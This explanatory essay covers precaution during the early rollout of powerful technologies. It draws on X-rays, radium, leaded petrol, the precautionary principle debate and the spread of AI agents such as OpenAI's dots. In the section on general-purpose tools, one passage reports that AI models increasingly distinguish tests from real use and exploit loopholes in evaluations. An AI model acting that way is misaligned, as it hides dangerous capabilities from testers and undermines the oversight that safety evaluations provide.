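# Precaution in the early rollout of powerful technologies, from X-rays to AI agents

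## What early rollout is and why it is hard to make safe

Early rollout is the period when people already use a powerful new technology in earnest but do not yet know its harms and safe limits well. The technology works and people want it, but whoever introduces it has to decide how many people may use it, and how soon, before its dangers are clear. Hospitals faced that decision with X-ray machines in the 1890s, and a company faces it today when it considers giving an AI system access to its employees' email.

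A hazard is a property or state that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. Exposure is how many people or systems the hazard can reach, and for how long. Faulty insulation in an electric heater is a hazard even while the heater sits in a warehouse. Exposure begins when customers plug such heaters in, and it grows as more are sold and as people keep using them. Precaution means acting to limit possible harm before it is proven, and the precautionary principle is a family of rules for applying precaution in policy.

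### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why waiting for better knowledge does not make the decision easier. While a technology is young, a society can still change its course easily but knows too little about its social effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

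When a technology is new, people often worry about the wrong thing. In October 1905 the trade paper Commercial Motor printed notes by an officer of the Automobile Club, who named dust as the chief cause of feeling against the motor car (*Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, 1905). Dust was a real nuisance, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust until the 1950s, and by then the city depended on cars. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that people can seldom predict a technology's unintended side effects until it is already widely used. Its examples are more recent technologies, chiefly social networking.

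The other half of the dilemma is that late control is expensive, partly because of money already spent. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision the "control cost". Where nobody can estimate it in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. He found the problem was worst in very large projects, such as nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure may save money while all goes well, but they slow the response when something turns out to be wrong.

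Dependence is another source of difficulty. People and institutions rearrange themselves around a technology until removing it would hurt them, which Collingridge called entrenchment. He described how this can reinforce itself in electricity supply. Planners forecast rising demand and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct, and building too little looks like the more expensive mistake. Unsafe habits can also become fixed inside an organisation when people come to treat a breach of a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

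Organised interests are another obstacle. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, offers a reason why they tend to side with the innovation. Its benefits are usually concrete and immediate, and particular people or firms can claim them. The harms tend to come late and to spread thinly over many people who did not expect them. A manufacturer therefore knows what a restriction would cost it, while the people it would protect may not know that they are at risk. Experts do not always correct this imbalance. Genus and Stirling cite the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous threshold for safe exposure.

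Experience shows that some technologies can be introduced safely, contrary to the strictest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new kind of engine, for example, emits pollutants that chemists already know how to measure and regulators know how to limit, even if the limits arrive after millions of polluting cars are on the road. Less was known about the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power, but control was strong, with a limited number of facilities or highly standardised designs, competent operators, several layers of backup, and hardly any political opposition to strict control in itself. Control was stronger still over research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) in the early 1970s, because research depends on funding and review. Scientists paused the work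 while experts assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article cautions that such successes may not be conclusive, because a few decades without a catastrophe may be too short a time to judge the risk of a rare one.

It also identifies where control has gone badly. This is more likely when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends mostly on how people choose to use it, or when the technology is so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. The article listed artificial intelligence as an example of the last kind years before ChatGPT was released.

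Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe much the same problem for governments today, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly but evidence about the risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society open to serious harm. Some have taken the first danger as a reason to wait. Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Better Future through AI*, written at the IT services company Cognizant, argued that Facebook and YouTube would probably not have produced so much creativity if they had been regulated from the start, and recommended watching AI development and regulating only when absolutely necessary. They may be right about the creativity, but their advice works only if regulators can still act once the need is obvious, which Collingridge doubted.

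Collingridge's answer to his dilemma receives less attention than the dilemma itself, as Genus and Stirling complain. He asked decision makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies in which they could discover a mistake quickly and correct it without great loss, rather than try to improve their forecasts.

### A simple model of expected harm

That advice can be put in terms of a rough formula:

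**expected harm = number exposed × rate of harm × severity × time until correction**

The number exposed is how many people use the technology or could be harmed by others' use of it. The rate of harm is the share of those people who suffer an incident in a given period, such as a month. Severity is the average damage per incident. Time until correction runs from the first exposure until people are no longer exposed to the hazard, so it includes the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it.

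Suppose that a company releases an AI assistant that pays invoices, and that one million people use it. Each month one user in 100,000 has a payment go to the wrong account, at an average loss of $20,000. The company needs six months to find the fault and repair it. That makes ten incidents a month, sixty in all, and an expected loss of $1.2 million. Different precautions act on different factors:

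| Factor | Without precaution | Precaution | With precaution | Expected loss if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number exposed | 1,000,000 users | Release to a small group first | 100,000 users | $120,000 |
| Rate of harm | 1 in 100,000 a month | Test before release and repair what the tests find | 1 in 200,000 a month | $600,000 |
| Severity | $20,000 | Cap the size of any payment | $2,000 | $120,000 |
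| Time until correction | 6 months | Give users a way to report faults and staff a way to switch the tool off | 1 month | $200,000 |

Because the factors multiply, modest precautions add up quickly. With all four in place the expected loss falls to $1,000.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because the factors affect one another. A small release limits the damage, but it also limits what anyone can learn from it. With all four precautions, the company should expect an average of only 0.5 incidents in the first month, and there is about a 61 percent chance that none will happen. Staff can hardly correct a fault within the month if it has not yet appeared.

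Growth has the opposite effect, because a slow response does more harm when adoption is faster. If the number of users starts at the same one million and rises by 10 percent a month, the first six months contain 7.7 million user-months of exposure (one user for one month each) and the first twelve contain 21.4 million. Taking twelve months instead of six to correct the fault then causes almost 2.8 times the harm.

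The model gives the same answer for sixty losses of $20,000 as for a single loss of $1.2 million, although a single large loss may ruin someone. It fits badly where harm is irreversible, or where injuries appear years after exposure ends, as cancers can after radiation. It also leaves out the benefits that people forgo while they wait. In an early rollout, the number exposed is usually the only factor that anyone knows with much confidence. The other three are guesses, and much of precaution consists of finding out how wrong they are before the number exposed grows large.

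### General-purpose tools and AI agents

The rate of harm is easier to guess for some products than for others. The maker of an insulin pump knows what the pump is for, so its engineers can list the drug, the range of doses, the kinds of patient and the likely mechanical failures, and test each of them. The list may be incomplete.

A general-purpose tool is one whose maker does not fix its uses, so its harms depend on what users connect it to and what they ask it to do. Bengio and colleagues similarly define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because the maker cannot list all the uses, tests cover only a sample of them, and the sample is likely to be small. An assistant that can connect to fifty applications has 1,225 possible pairs of applications and 19,600 possible sets of three, even before counting the different requests users might make.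 Users will find combinations that the testers did not think to try.

According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. Good behaviour in the sampled cases is therefore weaker evidence about the rest for an AI model than for a pump, which works the same way whether or not an engineer is watching.

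General-purpose tools are also awkward to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that when a tool can help or harm depending on its use, restrictions on the tool itself easily miss the harmful uses. Attention then moves to users' behaviour, which is harder to monitor, and regulating it affects people's liberties.

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. An ordinary chatbot produces text that a person has to read and act on before much can happen, but an agent may act without that step. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's dots agents, introduced in September 2026, as running continuously and acting without a prompt. They monitor connected email and calendars for changes the user may have missed, and each one browses the web from its own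 remote computer. With the user's permission, they can sign in to accounts on websites. They can also pay for purchases, though the user has to confirm every payment. In the model's terms, that confirmation lowers the rate of harm where a mistake would cost money, provided the user reads what is on the screen.

### Who decides

Three parties make the decisions in an early rollout. The developer builds the system, chooses its default settings and decides who may have it. The organisation that deploys it, such as an employer or a hospital, decides which staff may use it and which of the organisation's accounts and records to connect to it. The user decides what to ask for and what to approve.

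Dots show how the three sets of decisions overlap. Mediasat reports that OpenAI has switched the agents on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, so companies with these workspaces have them unless somebody there turns them off. An administrator who has not looked into the matter has in effect accepted the developer's choice. A private subscriber has no administrator and must make the organisation's decisions alone, including whether an agent should see an email archive.

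Each party also sees a different part of the evidence. The user notices that one message went to the wrong person. The employer may notice that this has happened in several departments. Only the developer can see the pattern across all customers, and only the developer can repair the model. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can change or withdraw it for everyone within hours, an advantage that car makers did not have in the 1950s. This makes the technical part of a correction fast, but it doesn't shorten the time people need to notice a problem or agree that it is one. The developer also loses this advantage once it publishes a model for others to download.

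### How fast exposure grows

The number of people exposed has risen very quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to OpenAI's public figures as compiled in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. By the autumn of 2026 it had 1.2 billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* cites an OpenAI product manager as saying that about 200 million of those users had arrived within two months. At that pace, a fault that takes two months to find reaches about 200 million people who were not yet users when it appeared. Growth may have slowed since then, because OpenAI still gave the figure as "more than 1.2 billion" at a briefing on 2 December. All these figures come from OpenAI itself.

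Adoption is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and that more than half the population uses it in some countries but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of the exposure in those regions is therefore still to come.

Fewer people use agents than use chatbots, and the weekly total does not separate the two. The number of people who pay for ChatGPT is a better guide to how many could soon have an agent, because OpenAI has now extended dots to its $20-a-month subscription worldwide. Mediasat puts the number of paying users at more than 100 million across consumer and business plans. That figure leaves out people who never signed up for an agent but are affected by one, such as those who receive its emails or sell it goods.

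## Noticing early warnings of harm

How soon a harm is corrected depends first on how people treat early reports of it. X-rays injured people within months of their discovery, and a chemist warned the US government about leaded petrol before motorists could buy it. In both cases governments took decades to impose binding limits, and most of that delay came after the first warning.

### X-rays

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and doctors began using them at once. The US Department of Energy handbook *Radiological Safety Training for Radiation-Producing (X-Ray) Devices* (1997) traces the first warnings through 1896. Thomas Edison reported eye injuries in March. By June people were warning experimenters not to get too close to the tubes, and by the end of the year there were reports of hair loss, reddened skin and lesions.

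One early X-ray injury resulted from a precaution. John Daniel of Vanderbilt University hoped to locate a bullet in a child's head. According to RAD Magazine's *Revision of the 2002 Medical and Dental Guidance Notes*, the dean of the medical department volunteered for a trial exposure first, and Daniel's report became one of the earliest published cases of X-ray injury.

Over several days in 1896, the American physicist Elihu Thomson deliberately injured himself by holding the little finger of his left hand in the direct X-ray beam, as Lambert recounts in *Radiation*. The damage was severe, and Thomson told others to avoid overexposure "or there may be cause for regret when too late". The first volume of the American X-ray Journal listed 69 injuries in 1897, according to Oregon State University's *Relevant Dates in Radiation Protection*.

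Many doctors explained the injuries away, some by blaming static electricity or unusually sensitive patients and some by denying that X-rays were harmful at all. Lambert adds that people assumed something they could neither see nor feel could not hurt them. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally developed severe radiation burns, had an arm amputated and died in 1904.

By then a Boston dentist, William Rollins, had worked out how to shield the tubes. He tested the shielding by leaving a photographic plate outside the tube and checking that it had not fogged after seven minutes. He published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904, some of which warned against X-raying pregnant women, but few doctors took his advice. The German Radiological Society issued the first published protection rules in 1913, 17 years after the first injuries, but they were voluntary. In 1928 an international congress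 set up a protection committee for X-rays and radium, and radiologists adopted a common unit of exposure, the roentgen. By 1934 researchers had counted more than 200 radiologists who had died of cancers attributed to radiation. Britain had no legal regulations until 1961.

Shoe shops began to use X-rays in 1920, long after Dally's death. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)* describes a wooden cabinet where customers put their feet in and looked down at an image of the bones inside their shoes. Only a millimetre of aluminium separated the feet from the X-ray tube. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 of these machines in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

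Scientists already knew that radiation was dangerous, but data on exposure in shoe shops did not appear until the late 1940s, according to Wisconsin 101, a local history project. In 1946 the American Standards Association set a limit of 2 roentgens to the feet in a five-second exposure. Surveys then found that more than 60 percent of the X-ray machines inspected exceeded this limit. The highest rate ORAU cites, 5.8 roentgens a second, would have delivered 29 roentgens in five seconds.

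The known victims of shoe-fitting X-ray machines worked with them. One saleswoman developed dermatitis after ten years of putting her hands in the beam, and a shoe model lost a leg. There were no reports of injured customers, but this is weak evidence that customers were unharmed, because someone who developed cancer decades later would have been unlikely to link it to X-rays in a shoe shop.

In 1957, Pennsylvania became the first state to ban shoe-fitting fluoroscopes. The Wisconsin Historical Society counts 34 state bans by 1960, while AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* gives 33 by 1970. In Britain and Canada, where historians have found no legislation against the machines, some shops kept using them until at least 1970.

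### Radium

Manufacturers used radium in luminous paint during the First World War. The painters, mostly young women in New Jersey and elsewhere, applied it by brush. They could work faster and earn more by shaping the brush tip with their lips, so they swallowed radium all day.

Theodore Blum, a New York dentist who treated former painters, was the first person to describe the resulting disease. In 1924 he published a paper on what he called "radium jaw". Lambert says that Blum blamed phosphorus, which is hard to reconcile with the name he chose. Harrison Martland, a New Jersey pathologist, recognised radium as the cause and began a study in 1925. Researchers eventually recorded 55 bone cancers among nearly 3,000 of these women.

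Specialists later used the painters' injuries to set the first standard for radium in the body at 0.1 microcuries, the amount that seemed to have no effect. The standard was based on the assumption that some dose was harmless. Radiation specialists gave up that assumption only in 1949, when they concluded that any exposure might carry some risk.

Martland's findings did not stop other people from selling radium as medicine. Between 1925 and 1930, customers bought 400,000 bottles of Radithor, a radium tonic that was supposed to cure ailments from stomach ulcers to impotence. The industrialist and golfer Eben Byers drank about 1,000 bottles and died of radiation-induced disease. Lambert writes that Byers's death did much to make attitudes to radium stricter.

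### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engine knock, the noise of petrol igniting too early. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace the warnings back to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

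General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, approve draft reports, and the Bureau had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to take part because he wanted an unbiased investigation. He soon lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil, one of Ethyl's owners.

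In October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and died within days. Four colleagues died soon after, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. At least six men had died at two other sites. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the US Bureau of Mines published its finding that animal tests indicated no risk to the public from leaded gasoline. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

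The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925 and planned to spend two or three days on the alternatives to lead, but the meeting ended in less than seven hours. The main dispute was over the burden of proof. Industry representatives blamed the deaths on careless workers and argued that streets were different from factories. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who spoke for them, pointed to the lack of evidence that the public was at risk. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, though few people knew it, said that 27 months of public sales should have been enough to reveal any poisoning.

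Henderson answered that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, said that an employer might control conditions in a factory, "but how can you control the whole country?" A doctor who had treated the workers wanted the fuel kept off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. Frank Howard of Ethyl in effect left the critics to prove that the additive was dangerous. He called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died.

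Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban as long as there were proper regulations. It also cautioned that longer exposure or wider use might still cause poisoning, and urged the Public Health Service to continue the research. The Service never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive.

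Leaded petrol was off the US market by 1986 and banned in Europe by 2000, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the last sales to July 2021 in Algeria, 99 years after Clark's letter.

### How people discount warnings

When illness comes long after exposure, warnings are easy to dismiss. A radiation burn appears quickly, but a cancer may take decades. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a limit for X-ray workers based on the dose that reddens skin. Lambert very roughly estimates this limit at 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the limit for workers when he was writing. Mutscheller's limit would have prevented burns, but nobody setting limits at the time seems to have expected cancer. Hayhurst made a similar mistake with his 27 months, because lead accumulates in the body and poisons people slowly.

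The social position of the victims may also matter. The petrol companies could blame their workers, and one factory's management said the men had "worked too hard". Radium's dangers drew wide attention only after the death of a rich man, although the evidence was also stronger by then. Status did not protect the radiologists, however, and members of a profession may be slow to accept that their own tools are hurting them. After a leading British radiologist died in 1921, newspapers questioned the shielding of X-ray tubes, and the Roentgen Society dismissed their articles as lurid.

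A seller who controls the evidence can mislead the public even without hiding a bad result. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol to a meeting of engineers and praised the fuel. By April 1925, after General Motors had invested in lead, he and his superior were telling the public that there was no known alternative. Kehoe's early research shows a less obvious problem. He compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that its presence was natural and could not be very harmful. His critics pointed out that the second group had probably been breathing the fumes too.

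People often treat a lack of studies as reassuring. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* calls this mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Even when a study has been done, it may be too small to detect a harm. Suppose leaded petrol had made one person in 500 ill within seven months. Even if all 252 people in the committee's study had been exposed, the study would have had a 60 percent chance of finding no cases. The same exposure among ten million people would have caused 20,000 cases. The agency adds that scientists traditionally take great care to avoid false alarms, often accepting a result only if chance would produce it less than one time in 20, but worry much less about missing a real effect.

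Dangerous practices sometimes end for reasons other than warnings of harm. The Wisconsin Historical Society attributes the decline of shoe-fitting machines less to regulation than to customers who no longer found them attractive. The Oxford Lead Symposium notes that lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, so the United States had an engineering reason to remove it from petrol as well as a medical one. If carmakers had chosen a catalyst that lead did not damage, the country might have taken longer to act on the medical evidence.

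### The Late Lessons project

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has collected histories of this kind in two volumes. For the first (2001), specialists wrote 14 case studies, including one on radiation. The editors asked them when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what that action or inaction cost, and what others could learn. The specialists found the question about costs the hardest. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol, had experts in each field review them, and included a study of false alarms.

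In nearly all the cases, the warning proved right and nobody acted in time. The cases are good evidence of how sound warnings fail, but readers can't use them to estimate what share of warnings are sound. Weak studies and research paid for by the seller probably accompany many harmless products too. The agency also picked authors who had already worked extensively on their subjects and so had detailed knowledge, and perhaps settled opinions.

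The first volume ends with twelve lessons. Seven of them deal directly with finding warnings or acting on them, and the European Environment Agency illustrates each with cases:

| Lesson | What happened when people neglected it |
|---|---|
| Monitor for the long term and research early warnings | British officials identified BSE ("mad cow disease") in 1986 but did not start research on whether cows pass it to their calves until 1989. Meanwhile the government cited the absence of evidence as reassurance. The research showed that cows do pass it on. |
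| Look for blind spots in the science | A satellite programme detected major ozone loss over Antarctica, but analysts set the results aside as suspect. Other scientists found the ozone hole in 1985, largely by accident. |
| Reduce obstacles between disciplines | Specialists in engines and air pollution assessed MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced lead, and largely disregarded what was known about its persistence in groundwater. |
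| Use lay and local knowledge | Workers were aware of illness from asbestos and from PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, before regulators recognised it. |
| Keep regulators independent | The UK body responsible for BSE answered first to the industry and only second to consumers. |
| Reduce institutional obstacles | The UK agriculture ministry did not tell the Department of Health about BSE until 17 months after it was first alerted. |
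| Act on reasonable grounds for concern | In 1969 a British committee asked for limits on antibiotics in livestock without waiting for more research. Governments later sidelined its advice, and nobody followed up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s. |

Lay knowledge needs checking like any other. Some asbestos workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at their firm's Christmas party as proof that asbestos was harmless, but this evidence left out the people asbestos had killed.

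The agency's first lesson is to respond to ignorance, meaning cases where people do not know what kind of harm to look for. Before 1974 nobody suspected that the refrigerant gases called CFCs could damage the ozone layer. But people already knew that these gases were new, lasted for many years and spread around the world. The agency argues that such properties are warning signs in themselves, because any harm would be widespread and slow to undo.

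### A procedure for handling warnings

A developer, an employer or a regulator could apply these lessons in five steps.

1. **Decide who looks.** Before release, appoint someone to collect reports of harm who does not answer to the sales department and can reach the person with the power to stop the rollout. Ask the most heavily exposed people first, since radiologists, shoe saleswomen and petrol workers were hurt before the general public. Include outsiders who may see the consequences, as Blum did. For an AI assistant that pays invoices, these would include suppliers whose money has not arrived.

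2. **Look for more than disasters.** Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, told the 1925 conference that deaths were a poor measure of the hazard because they left out workers who had survived with disabilities. Watch how people really use the technology, too. A description of dial painting that left out the painters' lips would have missed the main danger.

3. **Record what is normal before release.** Keep a comparison group that the technology has not reached, or Kehoe's mistake is easy to repeat. Log every report together with the extent of the exposure, including reports that seem to have an innocent explanation, because a second case may make the first look different.

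4. **Set the triggers in advance.** One credible report of serious harm with a plausible cause should be enough to stop adding users and begin an inquiry by someone the seller does not pay. A second independent case, or a successful attempt to reproduce the harm, should be enough to restrict the use that caused it. Staff can reproduce a software fault on a test copy, which is safer than Thomson's method. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* recommends adjusting the level of proof to the size of the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the cost of being wrong in either direction. Sweden's chemicals law of 1973 set different levels for the two sides: regulators could act on a scientific suspicion of risk, but manufacturers had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt.

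5. **Say what would close the case.** Lift the restriction if investigators find a convincing different cause, or if a study finds nothing and was large and long enough to have detected the harm. If somebody says that there is no evidence of harm, ask how many people the studies covered and for how long. If nobody has done a study, keep the restriction and commission one.

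## Weighing caution against the cost of delay

Even a sensible restriction can hurt people. Patients may die while a useful drug is still in trials, and a firm that holds back an AI assistant leaves its customers to do the work themselves. Anyone deciding whether to wait has to compare the harm that waiting might prevent with the benefits it postpones, usually without good evidence about either.

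### The weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy of the 1970s. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it. These versions require quite different things of a decision maker.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out only one reason for not acting, so a government may still decline to act because the damage would be minor or because the measure would cost too much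 for what it achieves.

The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the participants' statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and did not limit this to serious or irreversible harm or to cost-effective measures. They put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, and said that whoever decides must involve the people affected and examine every alternative, including no action.

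Both groups were concerned with health and the environment, but the difference also applies to other technologies. Suppose an official suspects that an AI assistant will send payments to the wrong accounts. Under the weak form, the official may cap the payments before the fault is proven. Under the strong form, the company has to show that the assistant is safe, and if its evidence is inconclusive, the assistant stays off the market. The strictness of the strong form depends on how much proof the official requires, which the Wingspread statement does not specify.

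Sunstein also describes intermediate forms, using a classification from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. The mildest version only stops regulators from treating uncertainty as a reason not to act. A stricter one keeps an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Of the other two, one requires the best available safety technology and the other bans the activity, in both cases unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

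### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which he considers a truism but a useful reply to people who demand certainty before they act. He objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a rule gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries a risk of that kind. For example, utilities may burn more coal if a country bans nuclear power, and patients may die if a regulator delays a drug they need.

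One of his examples is a proposal to lower the US limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. It would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, leaving their customers to use private wells, where the water could be worse. An official who followed the strong form would have had to both lower the limit because of the arsenic and keep it unchanged because of the wells.

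In Sunstein's view, people think the strong form of the precautionary principle is a clear guide because they notice only some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed benefit, so the side effects of a new drug trouble them more than the illnesses it would have cured. They also pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than to those that don't, such as heat waves.

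Noah Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that shifting the burden of proof makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, without demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. The Wingspread statement partly supports him, since it calls for a comparison of alternatives. Firms are also usually best placed to produce the evidence, and without such a duty they may not do so, as General Motors did not before it sold leaded petrol. But the rule is workable only if someone specifies in advance how much evidence is enough, because no company can prove that a general-purpose tool is harmless in every use.

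Another reply is to keep the principle for serious or irreversible harm, as the Rio Declaration does. This settles the question when only one of the two mistakes, acting too soon or waiting too long, is permanent. A company that delays publishing an AI model for download can still publish it next month, but it can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. The restriction helps less with medicines, because patients can die waiting for a drug as well as from its side effects.

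In guidance from February 2000, the European Commission called for proportionality. It said regulators should begin with a scientific evaluation, match their measures to their chosen level of protection, and examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. Sunstein finds most of this sensible, but he objects to putting health ahead of economic considerations as a general rule, because a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense. He suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. On these terms, he and the more moderate defenders of precaution disagree mainly about the estimates.

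### Permission by default

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, argued for the opposite starting point in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. In his view, society can deal with other problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer protection law, education and social pressure. His main reason was that people learn what a technology is good for and how to live with it by using it. He also argued that governments that plan around the worst cases will prevent the best ones. He pointed to the commercial internet, which the US government mostly allowed to grow in the 1990s without requiring firms to get prior approval.

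The internet is a favourable example for permission by default, because a firm could usually correct the mistakes of an early website cheaply. Remedies after the fact also require victims to notice the harm, trace it to its source and find someone to sue. A pedestrian who breathed lead from car exhaust could do none of this. Permission by default therefore suits technologies whose harms show up quickly and whose makers can repair the damage.

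Thierer's position is closer to the weak form of the precautionary principle than the slogans on either side suggest, since both allow restrictions on a seriously harmful technology. When the evidence of harm is suggestive but incomplete, the weak form, as stated in the Rio Declaration, allows governments to act, while Thierer would let people keep using the technology until the case against it is stronger.

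### What caution has cost

Foolish fears of new technology do little damage unless someone acts on them. An Ohio school board once called the steam railway "a device of Satan", according to the Brookings Institution's *History's message about regulating AI*, but the railways spread anyway. Laws based on such fears can do more damage.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Heavy steam engines frightened horses and damaged roads, so the rules had a purpose. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker and the speed limits, which then applied to the much lighter petrol cars that arrived from the continent. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 freed vehicles under three tons from the old rules and let them travel at up to 14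 miles an hour.

The 1865 Act, which people often blame for Britain's late start in making cars, probably did some harm. But Karl Benz patented his car only in 1886, so the Act can have held back petrol cars for about ten years at most. German and French engineers also had a lead in engines, and the effect of that lead is hard to separate from the effect of British law. It is clearer that Parliament kept applying rules for one machine to a very different one.

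There are better data on medicines. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) deadline for deciding on them. Paperwork had already been growing, but now it grew much faster. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948 and just over 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to an article published by the libertarian Cato Institute. By the mid-1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached American patients late or never.

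The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients had lost because of the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Because some of this fall might have happened without the law, he built a model of drug introductions from data for 1948 to 1962, based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new compounds a year after 1962. The actual number fell short by an average of 25 a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

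He also looked for the benefit Congress had wanted, less money wasted on useless drugs. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should drop as they learned the truth. He found little difference between demand shortly after launch and four years later, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. According to David Seidman's 1977 article on the debate, *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

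His evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs is fairly good. Britain had no such law, and the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 to only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. But the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and a model based on 15 years of data is weak grounds for blaming the law for everything that came later.

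The estimate of the net loss is much weaker. It relies on doctors noticing when a drug does not work, but Seidman describes a market in which they generally cannot tell without large controlled experiments. If doctors kept prescribing a useless drug, demand for it would stay steady and Peltzman would have counted no waste. His 1973 article also leaves out safety. He tried to estimate the law's effect on safety separately, but Seidman calls that estimate highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

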